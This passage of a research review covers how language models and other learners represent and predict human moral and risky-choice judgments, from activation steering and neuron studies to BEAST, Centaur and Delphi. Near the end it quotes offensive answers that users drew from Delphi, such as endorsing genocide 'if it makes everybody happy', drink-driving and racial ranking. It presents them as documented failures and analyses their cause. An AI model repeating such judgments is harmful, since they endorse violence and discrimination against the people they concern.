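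Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, tested whether 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters represent moral foundations and whether they use them. They used about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each foundation, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a play. They averaged the activations for one foundation and subtracted the average for scenarios in which someone breaks a social convention. This gives a direction, a list of numbers pointing from "convention" toward, say, "care". Because both sets describe violations, the difference should reflect more than general disapproval.

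The researchers then measured how far the activations for human-labeled Reddit posts lay along each direction. In the seven models without instruction training, each of the five directions weakly separated posts about its foundation from nonmoral posts. The median AUC ranged from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority, where guessing would give 0.5. These figures may be too high, because the researchers used the layer with the greatest separation for each model and foundation.

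To test whether the directions affect behavior, Yu and colleagues added a multiple of each one to a model's activations while it answered a moral questionnaire:

new activation = old activation + strength × direction

The researchers varied the strength of the push up to 20% of the activation's typical size, in either direction. For 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, they found a layer where the score for that foundation changed almost in proportion to the strength. They searched all layers for the steepest such response, so the result shows only that a suitable layer usually exists; the direction may not work throughout the model. The result also doesn't show whether a push toward one foundation, such as care, raises the scores for the others. In one eight-billion-parameter model, the strongest push moved the score by roughly 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Accuracy on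 a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.25 points in the 11 models they checked.

The effects carried over only partly to other questionnaires. For example, pushing models from authority toward care should make them endorse benevolence more and tradition less. Across six such measures and 14 models, 64 of 84 changes went in the expected direction, though two of the measures are composites that include the others. On a question about political views, only 4 of the 14 models changed in the expected direction.

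The directions also do not group as the theory predicts. The theory pairs care with fairness, and groups loyalty, authority and sanctity together. In 12 of the 14 models, fairness was closer to authority than to care, and in 12, sanctity was separate from the other four. Yu and colleagues nevertheless argue that the separate directions support theories with several moral foundations over theories that reduce morality to harm. This is weak support, because the researchers sorted the scenarios into five categories before computing the directions, and any five topics that a model can tell apart would produce five directions.

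### Does wording determine which neurons respond?

In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) recorded which neurons responded most strongly to 54 moral prompts, rather than starting from a theory's categories as Yu and colleagues did. They suspected that a prompt's surface vocabulary, such as words about railways or medicine, determines which features dominate, and that the model then forms its answer within that frame.

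The prompts included 31 trolley cases, each setting one life against five. In 15 of them, Dasdan and colleagues varied how to divert the trolley, for example with a lever, a software command or a bribe. In the other 16, they kept the lever and varied who the people were. Transluce, an interpretability platform, supplied AI-written descriptions of what each neuron responds to. The researchers counted a neuron as ethics-related if its description contained a listed word such as "harm" or "fairness", and they removed 88 false matches by hand.

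About 5% of the active neurons were ethics-related in every set of prompts, but the highest-ranked of these was typically third in the trolley cases and ninth in the other prompts. It was 78th for a prompt to rank the moral foundations, even though that prompt was full of moral vocabulary. Changing the mechanism also reordered the top eight neurons more than changing the people did, as the hypothesis predicts.

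These rankings are fragile. One neuron's description mentions ethical dilemmas and saving people. If that neuron isn't counted as ethics-related, the first ethics-related neuron in the trolley cases typically ranks sixth or seventh instead of third. Dasdan and colleagues also collected only one response per prompt for each type of measurement. Two of their prompts happened to have identical wording but shared only six of their ten highest-ranked neurons.

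Word matching could also explain the results. A neuron that responds to "lever" will rank high when the prompt contains that word, whether or not it affects the decision. The rankings include activity from the model's own answer, so an ethics-related neuron may be responding to moral language the model has just produced.

The model recommended intervening in 19 of the 31 trolley cases, gave no definite recommendation in 11, and recommended against intervening in one, a case with five wealthy people and one homeless person. These answers came from separate runs, so they cannot be matched to the neuron rankings. Dasdan and colleagues used no nonmoral prompts for comparison and changed no activations. They present the influence of framing as a hypothesis and say that testing it would require changing activations.

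### Moral judgment or judgment in general?

A component that affects a moral answer might respond to any judgment of conduct, or just to the word "morally", rather than specifically to morality. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, separated these possibilities using 227 pairs of short phrases. The phrases in each pair differ in one respect, such as whether someone comforts or mocks a crying child. Some pairs involve a moral standard, some involve prudence, etiquette, taste or evidence, and others describe things without judging anyone's conduct. Five people who did not know the intended categories rated the pairs.

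The researchers tested 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They had already identified ten attention heads in each model that affected moral answers. To find them, they copied a head's output from one prompt in a pair into the other and measured how much the answer changed. They then compared the ten heads' share of the total effect of all heads on moral pairs with their share on pairs involving other standards. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 with "morally" in the prompt and 0.90 without it. The ten heads were therefore no more important for moral judgments than for judgments about rudeness or imprudence.

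The heads matter for moral judgments. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a standard set of moral test cases, removing them eliminated 37% to 39% of the difference between the models' responses to acceptable and unacceptable conduct, while removing ten random heads eliminated 1% to 3%. But their role is broader than applying norms. Without "morally" in the prompt, they contributed just as much when something good or bad simply happened to a person.

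Liga and colleagues also examined learned features, which re-express a model's activations as a sum of a few patterns. The features that had seemed moral mostly detected the word "morally" or "ethically" at the end of the prompt. Even so, when asked which standard a pair involved, the models favored the human raters' category 81% to 92% of the time. In seven of eight models, removing or replacing the direction associated with moral words weakened the preference for the better version of a moral pair by 2% to 11%, and had less effect or none on other pairs. Information about morality thus has a small influence of its own on the verdict, but most of the influence these experiments traced comes from components also used in judging manners and prudence.

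## The same methods applied to choices without moral content

Some of the clearest tests of putting theory back into learned models use choices between gambles, such as $4 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. Psychologists and economists have theories that predict what percentage of people will choose each gamble in any pair. Several datasets also have much the same format, so researchers can train a model on one and test it on another. Testing across datasets showed that networks with very good held-out accuracy had partly learned how erratically one group of participants chose. Models of moral judgment could have the same fault.

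### Pretraining a network on a theory's predictions

People often turn down the gamble with the higher average payoff. The behavioral scientist Ido Erev and colleagues built BEAST, short for Best Estimate and Sampling Tools, to cover the many known cases of this kind in one theory. A simulated person in BEAST chooses gamble A over gamble B if:

(BEV_A − BEV_B) + (ST_A − ST_B) + e > 0

BEV is the person's best estimate of a gamble's average payoff, and e is random noise. ST is the average of a few outcomes that the person imagines, often in a biased way. For instance, the person may assume the worst, treat all outcomes as equally likely, or notice only whether an outcome is a gain or a loss. In the example above, the risky gamble is worth $5 on average, $1 more than the certain option. Someone who imagines only the worst outcomes also compares $0 with $4. This gives the certain option a $4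 advantage, which leaves it $3 ahead overall. BEAST simulates many people with different tendencies and predicts the share who choose each gamble.

The Choice Prediction Competitions of 2015 and 2018 were public contests to predict such shares for new problems. Each had fewer than 300 problems, too few to train a neural network from scratch, so Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues used BEAST to produce more training data (*Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, 2019). They generated about 100,000 new problems like those in the 2015 contest, computed BEAST's prediction for each, and trained a network to reproduce these predictions from twelve numbers describing the problem. Finally, they fine-tuned the network by continuing the training on real human choices, in steps small enough to preserve most of what it had learned from BEAST. They call the result a cognitive model prior.

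The contests measured accuracy by mean squared error, the average squared gap between the predicted and observed shares. Its square root gives a typical error in percentage points. These are the results on the 2015 test problems:

| Model | Mean squared error × 100 | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained only on human choices | 7.39 | 27 points |
| BEAST | 0.99 | 10 points |
| Contest winner, a modified BEAST | 0.88 | 9 points |
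| Combined model that uses BEAST's prediction as an input | 0.70 | 8 points |
| Network pretrained on BEAST | 0.53 | 7 points |

On the 2018 problems, the pretrained network scored 0.48, which is 16% below the winner's 0.57 and 31% below BEAST's 0.70. (Bourgin and colleagues give 16% as the improvement over BEAST, apparently by mistake.)

Bourgin and colleagues point out that researchers who keep trying new models on the same small public test set will eventually find one that fits it by luck. They therefore collected a much larger dataset, choices13k, through Amazon Mechanical Turk. It has 242,879 judgments on 13,006 problems, with an average of 16 participants per problem. Each participant received 75 cents plus a tenth of the winnings from one randomly selected problem. The team excluded anyone who chose the same side of the screen more than 80% of the time.

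With this much data, they could measure how the value of the prior depends on the size of the training set. They trained the network with and without the prior on increasing shares of about 10,400 problems and tested both versions on the other 2,600.

| Problems used for training | Reduction in squared error (× 100) from the prior |
|---|---|
| About 100 | 2.3 |
| About 2,600 | 0.09 |
| About 5,200 | 0.03 |
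| About 7,800 | 0.02 |
| About 10,400 | 0.002 |

With 100 problems, the prior cut the error from 3.9 to 1.6. With about 400, the pretrained network was slightly more accurate than a random forest (a method that averages many decision trees) trained on the full set. With the full set, the two networks had nearly equal errors, 0.945 and 0.947. Some of the remaining error is due to chance, because sixteen people's choices give only a rough estimate of how a whole population would choose.

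Choice models of the Moral Machine data had a similar advantage on small datasets and lost it on large ones. But the hybrid model always assumes that a girl counts equally on both sides, whereas pretraining only gives a network a starting point, which enough data can correct if the theory is false. A researcher could apply the method to moral judgment by pretraining a network on the hybrid model's predictions. To use the principle of double effect in the same way, a researcher would first have to specify how much a harm used as a means counts against the lives it saves.

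### Searching within classes of theory

A pretrained network is still hard to interpret, however well it predicts. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, put theory into the structure of the network instead. They used 9,831 of the choices13k problems and defined increasingly free classes of theory. A gamble has payoffs x and probabilities p, and each class restricts how people may combine them:

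| Class | Value of gamble A | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Σ x·p | Nothing subjective |
| Expected utility | Σ u(x)·p | A second $100 can matter less than the first |
| Prospect theory | Σ u(x)·π(p) | A 1% chance can feel larger than 1% |
| Value-based | Any function of A's payoffs and probabilities | Payoffs and probabilities can combine in any way |
| Context-dependent | Any function of both gambles | A's appeal can depend on the alternative |

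Economists usually choose a simple formula for the curve u. Peterson and colleagues instead trained a small neural network to learn the best curve from the data, and kept the rest of the formula fixed. The network's accuracy therefore estimates how well the best theory of that form could predict people's choices. If a less restrictive class of theories predicts choices on new problems much better, people must be doing something that the stricter class rules out.

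Expected utility with the best curve predicted the more popular gamble in 81.4% of held-out problems. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, reached 82.3%, and the context-dependent network reached 84.8%. The largest improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other. A prize of $10 might seem large next to a gamble that pays at most $2, and small next to one that could pay $50. Further tests showed that most of this effect came from the competing gamble's payoffs, while its probabilities added little.

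The researchers then looked for the problems where the best network most outperformed the classic theories, much as in SRM. The gaps were largest when one gamble was plainly better or when a problem set a likely loss against high uncertainty. They built a "mixture of theories" to address both. It has two utility curves and two probability curves, and small networks set how these are blended for each pair of gambles. If one gamble is better in every respect, the model skips the curves and predicts the same learned percentage every time.

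This mixture reached 84.2%, had a slightly lower squared error than the unconstrained network, and needed less data. Its curves are also familiar. One utility curve treats gains and losses alike, and the other gives losses more weight. One probability curve is a straight line, and the other exaggerates small chances. It is harder to see when each curve applies, because networks select the curve. Peterson and colleagues could only identify the properties that best predict the selection, such as the largest and smallest payoffs.

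SRM's contrasts for the Moral Machine are also context effects, since the extra preference for a human applies only when the alternative is an animal. In both cases, researchers nearly matched a network with a readable model by letting the value of an option depend on the alternative.

### Networks that learned one sample's noise

Peterson and colleagues confirmed their main findings on 1,000 further problems with new participants, but they also recruited these participants online. The participants in the two prediction contests were students who made their choices in Israeli laboratories. Other researchers later checked whether networks trained on one group's choices could predict the other's.

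Models trained on one dataset did not predict the other well. A network pretrained on BEAST and fine-tuned on the 2015 laboratory data had a typical error of 7 points on new laboratory problems and 17 points on choices13k. Networks trained on choices13k were the best models on that dataset, but they predicted the laboratory choices less accurately than a random forest did. If the two datasets had come from the same population, the additional data should have improved the networks' predictions on the smaller one. Their failure was a sign of dataset bias, a pattern that comes from how the data were collected or from whom.

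The two datasets share few problems, so the researchers could not compare the participants' answers directly. Instead, they trained a network on each dataset and compared the two networks' predictions for the same gambles. The network trained on the online data made predictions closer to 50%, especially when one gamble was clearly better. The gambles' raw payoffs and probabilities explained little of this difference, while features from psychological theory explained about half. An automatic method for attributing a network's predictions to its inputs did not straightforwardly reveal these features.

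One of the most informative features was dominance. A gamble dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every payoff and a better chance of reaching some. For example, a 60% chance of $10 dominates a 50% chance of $10. On most problems where one gamble dominated the other, 84% to 100% of laboratory participants chose the better gamble, compared with 62% to 97% of online participants. Differences in taste can't easily explain this gap, because even a very cautious person has no reason to prefer the dominated gamble.

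The researchers therefore suspected that the online participants chose more randomly. They took the laboratory network's prediction, p, and added two kinds of noise:

P = 0.276 × 0.5 + 0.724 × logistic(0.624 × log-odds of p)

In this model, 27.6% of people guess. The others choose as laboratory participants would, but less consistently, because the model multiplies their log-odds, the difference in value that the logistic rule turns into a probability, by 0.624. If the laboratory network predicts that 95% will choose the better gamble, the log-odds fall from 2.94 to 1.84, which lowers the prediction to 86%. Including the guessers lowers it further, to 76%.

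The correction reduced the laboratory network's squared error on choices13k from 2.69 to 1.49 (again multiplied by 100). This closed more than half of the gap to a network trained on choices13k.

The researchers estimated both noise parameters from choices13k, so the result does not prove that 28% of participants guessed. The groups also differed in country, pay and the number of rounds they played, and noise left almost half of the gap unexplained. The laboratory sample may not be the right standard either, since students in laboratories also fail attention checks. But the finding weakens one part of the mixture of theories, because the fixed percentage it learned for dominated gambles describes the online participants and would be too low for the students.

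Held-out accuracy could not have revealed the problem, because the held-out choices came from the same online population, so learning that population's noise improved a network's score.

### What the same noise would do to moral weights

If some Moral Machine players clicked at random, a network trained on their choices would reproduce the resulting distortion, and researchers using SRM could mistake it for a moral pattern. Suppose that two considerations each add 1.0 to the value of one side. Among attentive players, 73% choose that side when one consideration applies and 88% when both do. If 27.6% of all players click at random, the recorded shares fall to 67% and 78%. These shares correspond to value differences of 0.70 and 1.24, so the second consideration seems to add only 0.54.

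An additive model cannot fit that pattern, but an accurate network will, so the researcher may again add a feature for a combination that no player makes. The other kind of noise is less harmful here because it shrinks all the weights by the same factor, so a child who counts 1.4 times as much as an adult still does.

Follow-up experiments by Agrawal and colleagues give some evidence about how large this effect might be. The experiments used attention checks, and their participants saved an ordinary man over a dog more often than the website's players had. Extra noise on the website would produce that difference. But noise can only move a percentage toward 50%, not past it. In some versions of the choice between a criminal and a dog, most website players saved the dog, while most of the new participants saved the criminal. At least for criminals, the two groups must have differed in more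 than how carefully they chose.

A better test would copy the one for gambles. Researchers could train a model on the Moral Machine data, test it on people recruited differently, and include some dilemmas with an obvious answer, such as saving everyone or no one. Answers to the obvious dilemmas would show how much of any shift toward 50% comes from carelessness. The rest could be a real difference in moral judgment.

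### Giving the theory to the model as features

Another way to use BEAST is to give its components to a learning algorithm as extra inputs. BEAST-GB does this with gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. It won the 2018 contest. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues report in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019) that it also outperformed deep learning on large datasets. In the 2025 revision, they add that BEAST-GB beat dozens of behavioral models on two such datasets. It also predicted choices in new experimental settings better than carrying over the choices people had made in another setting.

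Theoretical features do not help every algorithm. Bourgin and colleagues list results from the 2015 contest in which a random forest with features derived from BEAST had a squared error of 0.87, better than BEAST's 0.99. A neural network with the same features had an error of 1.81. Trees may suit these features because they can use a feature in some cases and ignore it in others, but the comparison does not establish the reason.

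BEAST-GB uses the theory in BEAST as features, which remain available however much data the researcher adds. Bourgin and colleagues instead fine-tuned a network that had learned from BEAST, and fine-tuning gradually overwrites what the network learned. This difference may explain why BEAST-GB succeeded even though Bourgin and colleagues found that the value of theory almost disappears with 10,000 problems. In moral judgment, the contrasts that SRM added to the Moral Machine model are also features. Yet features can become redundant too, since Agrawal and colleagues found that supplying the main six contrasts to their network helped only when it had little training data. Whether a feature becomes redundant may depend on how easily the network can work it out from the raw inputs.

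All of these models work only on gambles described in numbers. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) adapts both approaches to lotteries described in words. One adaptation pretrains language models on 20,000 choices labeled by BEAST, and the other uses language models to extract BEAST-like features from the text. Most moral cases also come as text, so a model of everyday moral judgment would need methods closer to these.

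### Centaur, a general model of experimental behavior

SRM normally needs a large dataset for each new task to train the reference network. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this requirement in *Centaur* by training one model on many kinds of experiment. They rewrote 160 psychological experiments as text, with each participant's instructions, choices and feedback in order. The collection, called Psych-101, covers 60,092 people and about 10.7 million choices in areas such as memory, learning and gambling. It includes choices13k and data from the 2018 contest.

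Centaur is Llama 3.1 70B, a language model made by Meta, fine-tuned to predict the participants' responses in these texts. The training left Llama's own numbers unchanged and added a small correction in each layer:

Y = XW + α·X·L₁·L₂

Here X is the layer's input, W is the original table of weights, and α sets the strength of the correction. L₁ and L₂ are narrow tables, so they add few new values. If W had 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it would contain 64 million numbers. With a width of 8, as in Centaur, L₁ and L₂ would contain 128,000 between them. In total, the additions amount to 0.15% of Llama's size.

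Binz and colleagues held out a tenth of the participants in each experiment and compared Centaur with models that specialists had designed for particular tasks. Centaur gave people's actual responses a geometric mean probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialized models. They mention one experiment where a specialized model did better, but their published scores show two.

Much of this advantage comes from Centaur reading all of a participant's earlier choices before predicting the next one, while the specialized models used one set of parameters for everybody. When Binz and colleagues made Centaur predict each response separately, on choices13k and on a set of choices between earlier and later rewards, it only matched the specialized models. Kim and colleagues' hierarchical model of the Moral Machine also learns from a person's earlier answers, but through explicit weights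 that a researcher can read.

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on moral decisions using the Moral Machine, one of six additional tasks that were not in Psych-101. They report that Centaur captured human behavior robustly across the six tasks, while smaller models and models without the fine-tuning did so less consistently. They present the scores only in a chart and describe no comparison with a choice model, so it is unclear whether Centaur predicts these dilemmas better than a choice model with 22 weights. Centaur also failed a later test with reworded moral scenarios, discussed below.

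### Centaur as the reference for a small dataset

Binz and colleagues used Centaur for SRM on an experiment with fewer than a hundred participants. Participants repeatedly judged which of two products was better after seeing which products each of four experts approved. When an expert approved only one of the two, that expert was right 90%, 80%, 70% or 60% of the time, depending on the expert. Earlier researchers had proposed three strategies: count the approvals, weight each approval by the expert's reliability, or follow the most reliable expert who approved only one product.

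DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason step by step, suggested a fourth. It proposed that people count approvals and consult the best expert only to break a tie. This fitted better than the other three, with an AIC of 181.7, but Centaur did far better, at 72.5. The researchers then inspected the ten responses where Centaur had the largest advantage. In all of them, the participant had chosen the product with fewer approvals because a more reliable expert favored it. They therefore replaced the strict rule with a blend:

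value = s × (best-expert score) + (1 − s) × (number of approvals)

The best-expert score counts the four experts' approvals as 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, from best expert to worst. Suppose that only the best expert approves of product A and only the two worst approve of product B. A leads by 0.625 on the best-expert score, and B leads by 1 on the number of approvals. The model favors A if s is above about 0.62. When s was fitted separately to each participant, the AIC fell to 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's.

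The gain in prediction is large, but the explanation is doubtful. Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine two simple rules rather than add up weighted ratings, yet a blend of two weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. With s at 0.5, the four experts' approvals have weights of 1, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.56. The new model differs from the rejected one mainly in letting these weights vary from person to person instead of fixing them at the experts' stated reliabilities. The data fit either someone who blends two rules or someone who trusts the best expert more than the stated reliabilities justify.

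The example is also an easier test of Centaur than it appears. Centaur's training data included other participants in the same experiment, though not the people analyzed, so the example does not test Binz and colleagues' claim that Centaur works without any data from the task in question. A small study of an unfamiliar moral question would be a harder test, and the researcher would have few answers for checking whether Centaur was good enough to act as the reference.

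### Automating the revision

In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz and colleagues also automated the search for patterns in the poorly predicted cases, using the same product experiment. Their program fits a simple model to each participant and selects the responses to which Centaur gave at least 1.05 times the probability that the simple model did. It sends these responses and the simple model's code to Qwen3-32B, another reasoning model, which returns revised code. The cycle runs five times.

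Binz and colleagues started ten runs from each of the three older strategies. After five rounds, the average AIC was 80.7, close to Centaur's 72.5, and the best model scored 71.7. Several runs produced models that give extra weight to the most reliable expert, an idea the researchers had also found by hand.

The best score probably overstates how well the method performs, because it is the lowest from thirty runs and AIC penalizes a model's adjustable parameters but not the many versions of the code that the program tried. Testing the winning code on new participants would correct for this.

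The program also selects cases differently from Agrawal and colleagues, who compared the two models' predictions. It selects them partly by what the participant chose, which reintroduces some of the noise. Suppose that 95% of people would choose one product, the simple model predicts exactly that, and Centaur predicts 85%. Whenever someone chooses the other product by mistake, Centaur will have given that choice three times the probability, 15% against 5%. The program will then report that the simple model failed, although the simple model's prediction was perfect.

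Binz and colleagues demonstrated the automated method only on this product task. For the Moral Machine, a researcher could start from the hybrid model's code and have the program search for contrasts such as humans against animals. The researcher would first need to show that Centaur predicts people's answers to these dilemmas better than the hybrid model does, because otherwise the program could revise the model to copy Centaur's mistakes.

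## Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million everyday judgments

The Moral Machine's dilemmas are all about whom a car should kill, and most models of them receive each case as a list of numbers. People more often judge smaller matters, such as ignoring a friend's phone call, and describe them in words. Delphi is a language model that predicts these everyday judgments. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, put it online on October 14, 2021, according to The Verge's *The AI oracle of Delphi uses the problems of Reddit* (2021). They described it in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) and published the full study in 2025 as *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues).

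Delphi takes an action, a question or a statement as input. It labels an action, or a question about one, as positive, negative or discretionary (up to the individual), and adds a short phrase such as "it's rude". For a statement such as "women cannot be scientists", it outputs agreement or disagreement with a phrase such as "no, women can".

Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi on examples of moral judgments rather than on moral principles, citing a 1951 proposal by the philosopher John Rawls. They argue that people have not agreed on which principles are right, and that AI systems could not reliably apply abstract rules to complicated situations. Delphi began as T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion adjustable numbers. Researchers had already fine-tuned T5-11B on common-sense questions to make a model called Unicorn. Jiang and colleagues then fine-tuned Unicorn for about 72 hours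 on a collection of judgments they named the Commonsense Norm Bank.

When Jiang and colleagues skipped the common-sense stage, the model's accuracy at telling bad actions from others fell only from 93.5% to 93.3%. Bourgin and colleagues' pretraining on a theory of gambles also lost nearly all its value once the network had plenty of human choices to learn from.

### Where the judgments come from

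The Norm Bank contains 1.7 million examples, but Jiang and colleagues collected no new judgments for it. They compiled it mainly from four existing datasets. (A fifth supplied about 28,000 comparisons between pairs of actions, which the study mostly leaves aside.)

| Dataset | Examples in the Norm Bank | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1,449,000 | Rules of thumb about everyday situations |
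| Moral Stories | 144,000 | A moral and an immoral action for the same situation |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | Online posts, marked as offensive or not |
| ETHICS | 21,000 | Short scenarios with a clear answer |

Social Chemistry supplies 87% of the examples. Its creators took situations from two Reddit forums, an advice column and a collection of short stories, and paid crowdworkers to write rules of thumb about them. Each rule combines a judgment, such as "it's rude", with an action, such as "running the blender at 5am". Jiang and colleagues used the action as the question and the judgment as the answer. Each of these examples therefore records one worker's judgment of an action, described in the worker's own words. Unlike the Moral Machine's data for many dilemmas, it does not show how a group of people divided over the same case.

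The labels in the other datasets are simpler. Moral Stories pairs an action that follows a norm, labeled "good", with one that breaks it, labeled "bad". For Social Bias Frames, the action is saying or posting something, and it is bad if annotators found the post offensive or lewd. ETHICS deliberately leaves out divisive questions such as mercy killing. Where a dataset had only a two-way label, Jiang and colleagues drew a matching phrase from a list they had written.

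They then used templates to turn each judgment into several examples. One Moral Stories action is "Mike goes to a boxing gym to hit heavy bags". A second version adds that Mike failed a big test and is frustrated, and a third also adds that he wants to release his frustrations physically. Each version also appears as a question, and all six have the answer "it's fine". For statements, a program reversed the judgment in a rule, so "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" also produced "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", with the answer "no, it is kind". The program also varied the grammar, for instance between "eating pizza" and "ate pizza".

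The figure of 1.7 million therefore overstates how many judgments people made. Social Chemistry has 292,000 rules, which produced an average of about five examples each. The rewriting should make Delphi less sensitive to phrasing, but it can't teach the model when an added circumstance changes the answer, because all the versions of an action share a label. Delphi had to learn that by comparing different rules, or from the paired actions in Moral Stories.

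The annotators were also few and similar. Social Chemistry had 137 workers, of whom 89% were white and 94% had spent at least ten years in the United States. Of the Moral Stories workers, 98.5% lived in the United States. ETHICS reports no such information. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi mainly reflects educated, white American crowdworkers, and its answers about other countries are uneven. It classified greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, which is roughly right, but it also classified eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people find it offensive. The Moral Machine's players came from all over the world, though they were not a representative sample either.

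### What 92.8% measures

The headline result is that Delphi matches people's judgments on 92.8% of held-out examples. The 2025 study by Jiang and colleagues describes this as agreement with the crowdworkers' labels. The tables in the 2021 paper show that it is an average of two scores from human raters, who decided whether Delphi's phrases were plausible. Three raters saw each of 1,000 examples from each type of entry, and the majority decided. Other measures give quite different figures:

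| Measure | Delphi | Always giving the commonest label |
|---|---|---|
| Actions, three labels | 80.4% | 40.6% |
| Actions, positive and discretionary combined | 93.5% | 66.1% |
| Statements, agree or disagree | 98.0% | 50.0% |
| Actions, raters accept the phrase | 91.2% | – |
| Statements, raters accept the phrase | 94.3% | – |

The three-label score is the most comparable to the held-out accuracy reported for other models in this field. It rises by 13 points when positive and discretionary count as one label, so most of Delphi's errors confuse actions that are good with actions that are merely allowed. Many of these errors are minor. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, Delphi labels "eating apples" discretionary, although one could call it good. The 98% score for statements is partly due to the templates. Half of the statements are reversed rules, such as "it's wrong to turn down trips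 you don't want to attend", and many of these sound odd enough to reject at once.

A smaller version of Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy with surprisingly little of the Norm Bank, about 1,400 examples or 0.1% of the training data. Training on the full set raised accuracy to 93.2%, which roughly halves the errors. Agrawal and colleagues' network needed far more data to overtake a choice model, but it started with no knowledge of what a doctor or a dog is. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about ordinary conduct, which works as a structured prior. It may then need only a small sample to learn which of that conduct counts as "bad".

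Variety in the training examples helped more than quantity. Jiang and colleagues trained one model only on simple actions, such as "speaking", and another on a mixture that included circumstances, such as "speaking loudly in a library". The model trained on the mixture reached 89.7% accuracy, compared with 87.1% for the model trained on simple actions, even though the set of simple actions was seven times larger.

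### Comparisons with GPT-3 and GPT-4

Jiang and colleagues compared Delphi with OpenAI's general models of the time. GPT-3 (2020) scored 60.2% with no examples in its prompt and 82.8% with thirty. GPT-3.5 (2022) and GPT-4 (2023) scored 79.4% and 79.5% with no examples. Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training alone does not enable a model to fully predict moral judgments, and that AI systems need explicit teaching.

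These models are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, and even at the time they were doubtful evidence for that conclusion. GPT-3's 60.2% comes from an automatic comparison of labels, while Delphi's 92.8% comes from human raters. Delphi had also trained on more than a million examples in the Norm Bank's format, while the general models were given thirty at most. GPT-4 was far more capable than GPT-3.5 on most tests but did no better on this one, and GPT-3 with thirty examples beat them both. This suggests that a good part of Delphi's advantage came from having learned the Norm Bank's conventions, such as when its annotators wrote "it's okay" and when they wrote "it's good".

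### Adding circumstances to a simple act

Predicting how circumstances change a moral judgment is harder than predicting that people disapprove of stealing, so Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations by adding details to simple acts. Delphi's answer for "killing a bear" was "it's wrong". Its answer was "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, but "it's wrong" for killing a bear to please a child. Delphi also classed mowing the lawn late at night as rude, but not "if you live in the middle of nowhere".

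These are interactions of the kind that an additive choice model can't represent, and Delphi learned them without anyone naming a feature. It was right about 88.7% of the situations. GPT-3 reached 72.6% with thirty examples and 75.4% with three. (The published lead of 16.1 points is over the weaker of these two scores.)

In the 2025 study, whenever an added detail led people to judge an act more or less favorably, Delphi's prediction moved in the same direction. It matched both the direction and the size of the change in 74.5% of cases. If people call an act good and a variant of it bad, a model that moves from neutral to bad has the direction right but the size wrong.

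Delphi's perfect record on direction is impressive, but the researchers wrote the situations themselves, and other examples they report are much less consistent. In Delphi's answers, practicing the drums was okay at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30. Torturing a cat "in secret" was cruel, but doing so "if others don't see it" was okay. Killing "a cute bear" was still wrong, while killing "an ugly bear" was not.

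Delphi's training also helped on tests based on philosophers' theories, several of which are in ETHICS. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned both Delphi and Unicorn on 100 examples from each test. In the deontology test, a model judges whether an excuse is reasonable or whether a duty belongs to a role, and it gets credit only if it answers all four items in a group of similar ones correctly. Delphi scored 49.6% and Unicorn 24.7%. Training on the Norm Bank helped much less in the utilitarian test, which asks which of two experiences is more pleasant. Delphi scored 84.9%, while T5-11B, which had no moral or common-sense training, scored 82.8%. This difference makes sense because Delphi's training data are mostly short rules about conduct.

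### What users found

AI2 (2021) reported that Delphi received millions of entries within a few weeks. Some of its answers were appalling. IFLScience's *Ethical AI Trained to Offer Moral Advice* repeats an example published by Vox, in which Delphi was asked "should I commit genocide if it makes everybody happy?" and replied "you should". B&T's *Artificial Intelligence Bot Turns Racist, Homophobic After Hanging Around Humans Too Long* lists others, including that having a few beers while driving was fine "because it hurts no one" and that being a white man was "more morally acceptable" than being a Black woman.

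Other answers were inconsistent. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's own children as reasonable and spending $15,000 or $15 million as okay, and rejected only $15 billion. B&T reported that Delphi called abortion murder, while The New York Times' *Can a machine learn morality?* (2021) reported that when a user asked whether to have one, the answer was "Delphi says: you should."

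Some of the situations in Social Chemistry came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, but crowdworkers supplied the judgments. Some coverage blamed Reddit, and IFLScience replied that Delphi had not learned its morality from that forum.

The genocide answers have a more specific cause. Jiang and colleagues found that Delphi rated "performing genocide" as wrong but as acceptable "if it creates jobs". They observe that harmless phrases that usually accompany good actions can wrongly reverse a judgment. The Norm Bank has many examples about rudeness and few about weighing mass murder against a benefit. With so few examples, the network answered as an additive model would, letting a good enough consequence cancel any wrong. In the bear examples, it had learned that an excuse can matter for one act and not another, but this did not extend to acts its annotators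 rarely wrote about.

The researchers responded by changing both the website and the model. According to The New York Times, the website replaced "said" with "speculated" when presenting Delphi's answers, and a disclaimer warned people not to use them as advice. Visitors also had to tick three boxes before asking anything, according to Carnegie Council.

These reports do not show how often Delphi failed, because users were trying to provoke it and the worst of several million answers were the ones that spread. Estimating a failure rate requires a fixed set of questions.

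### Thirty-eight rights and 213 groups
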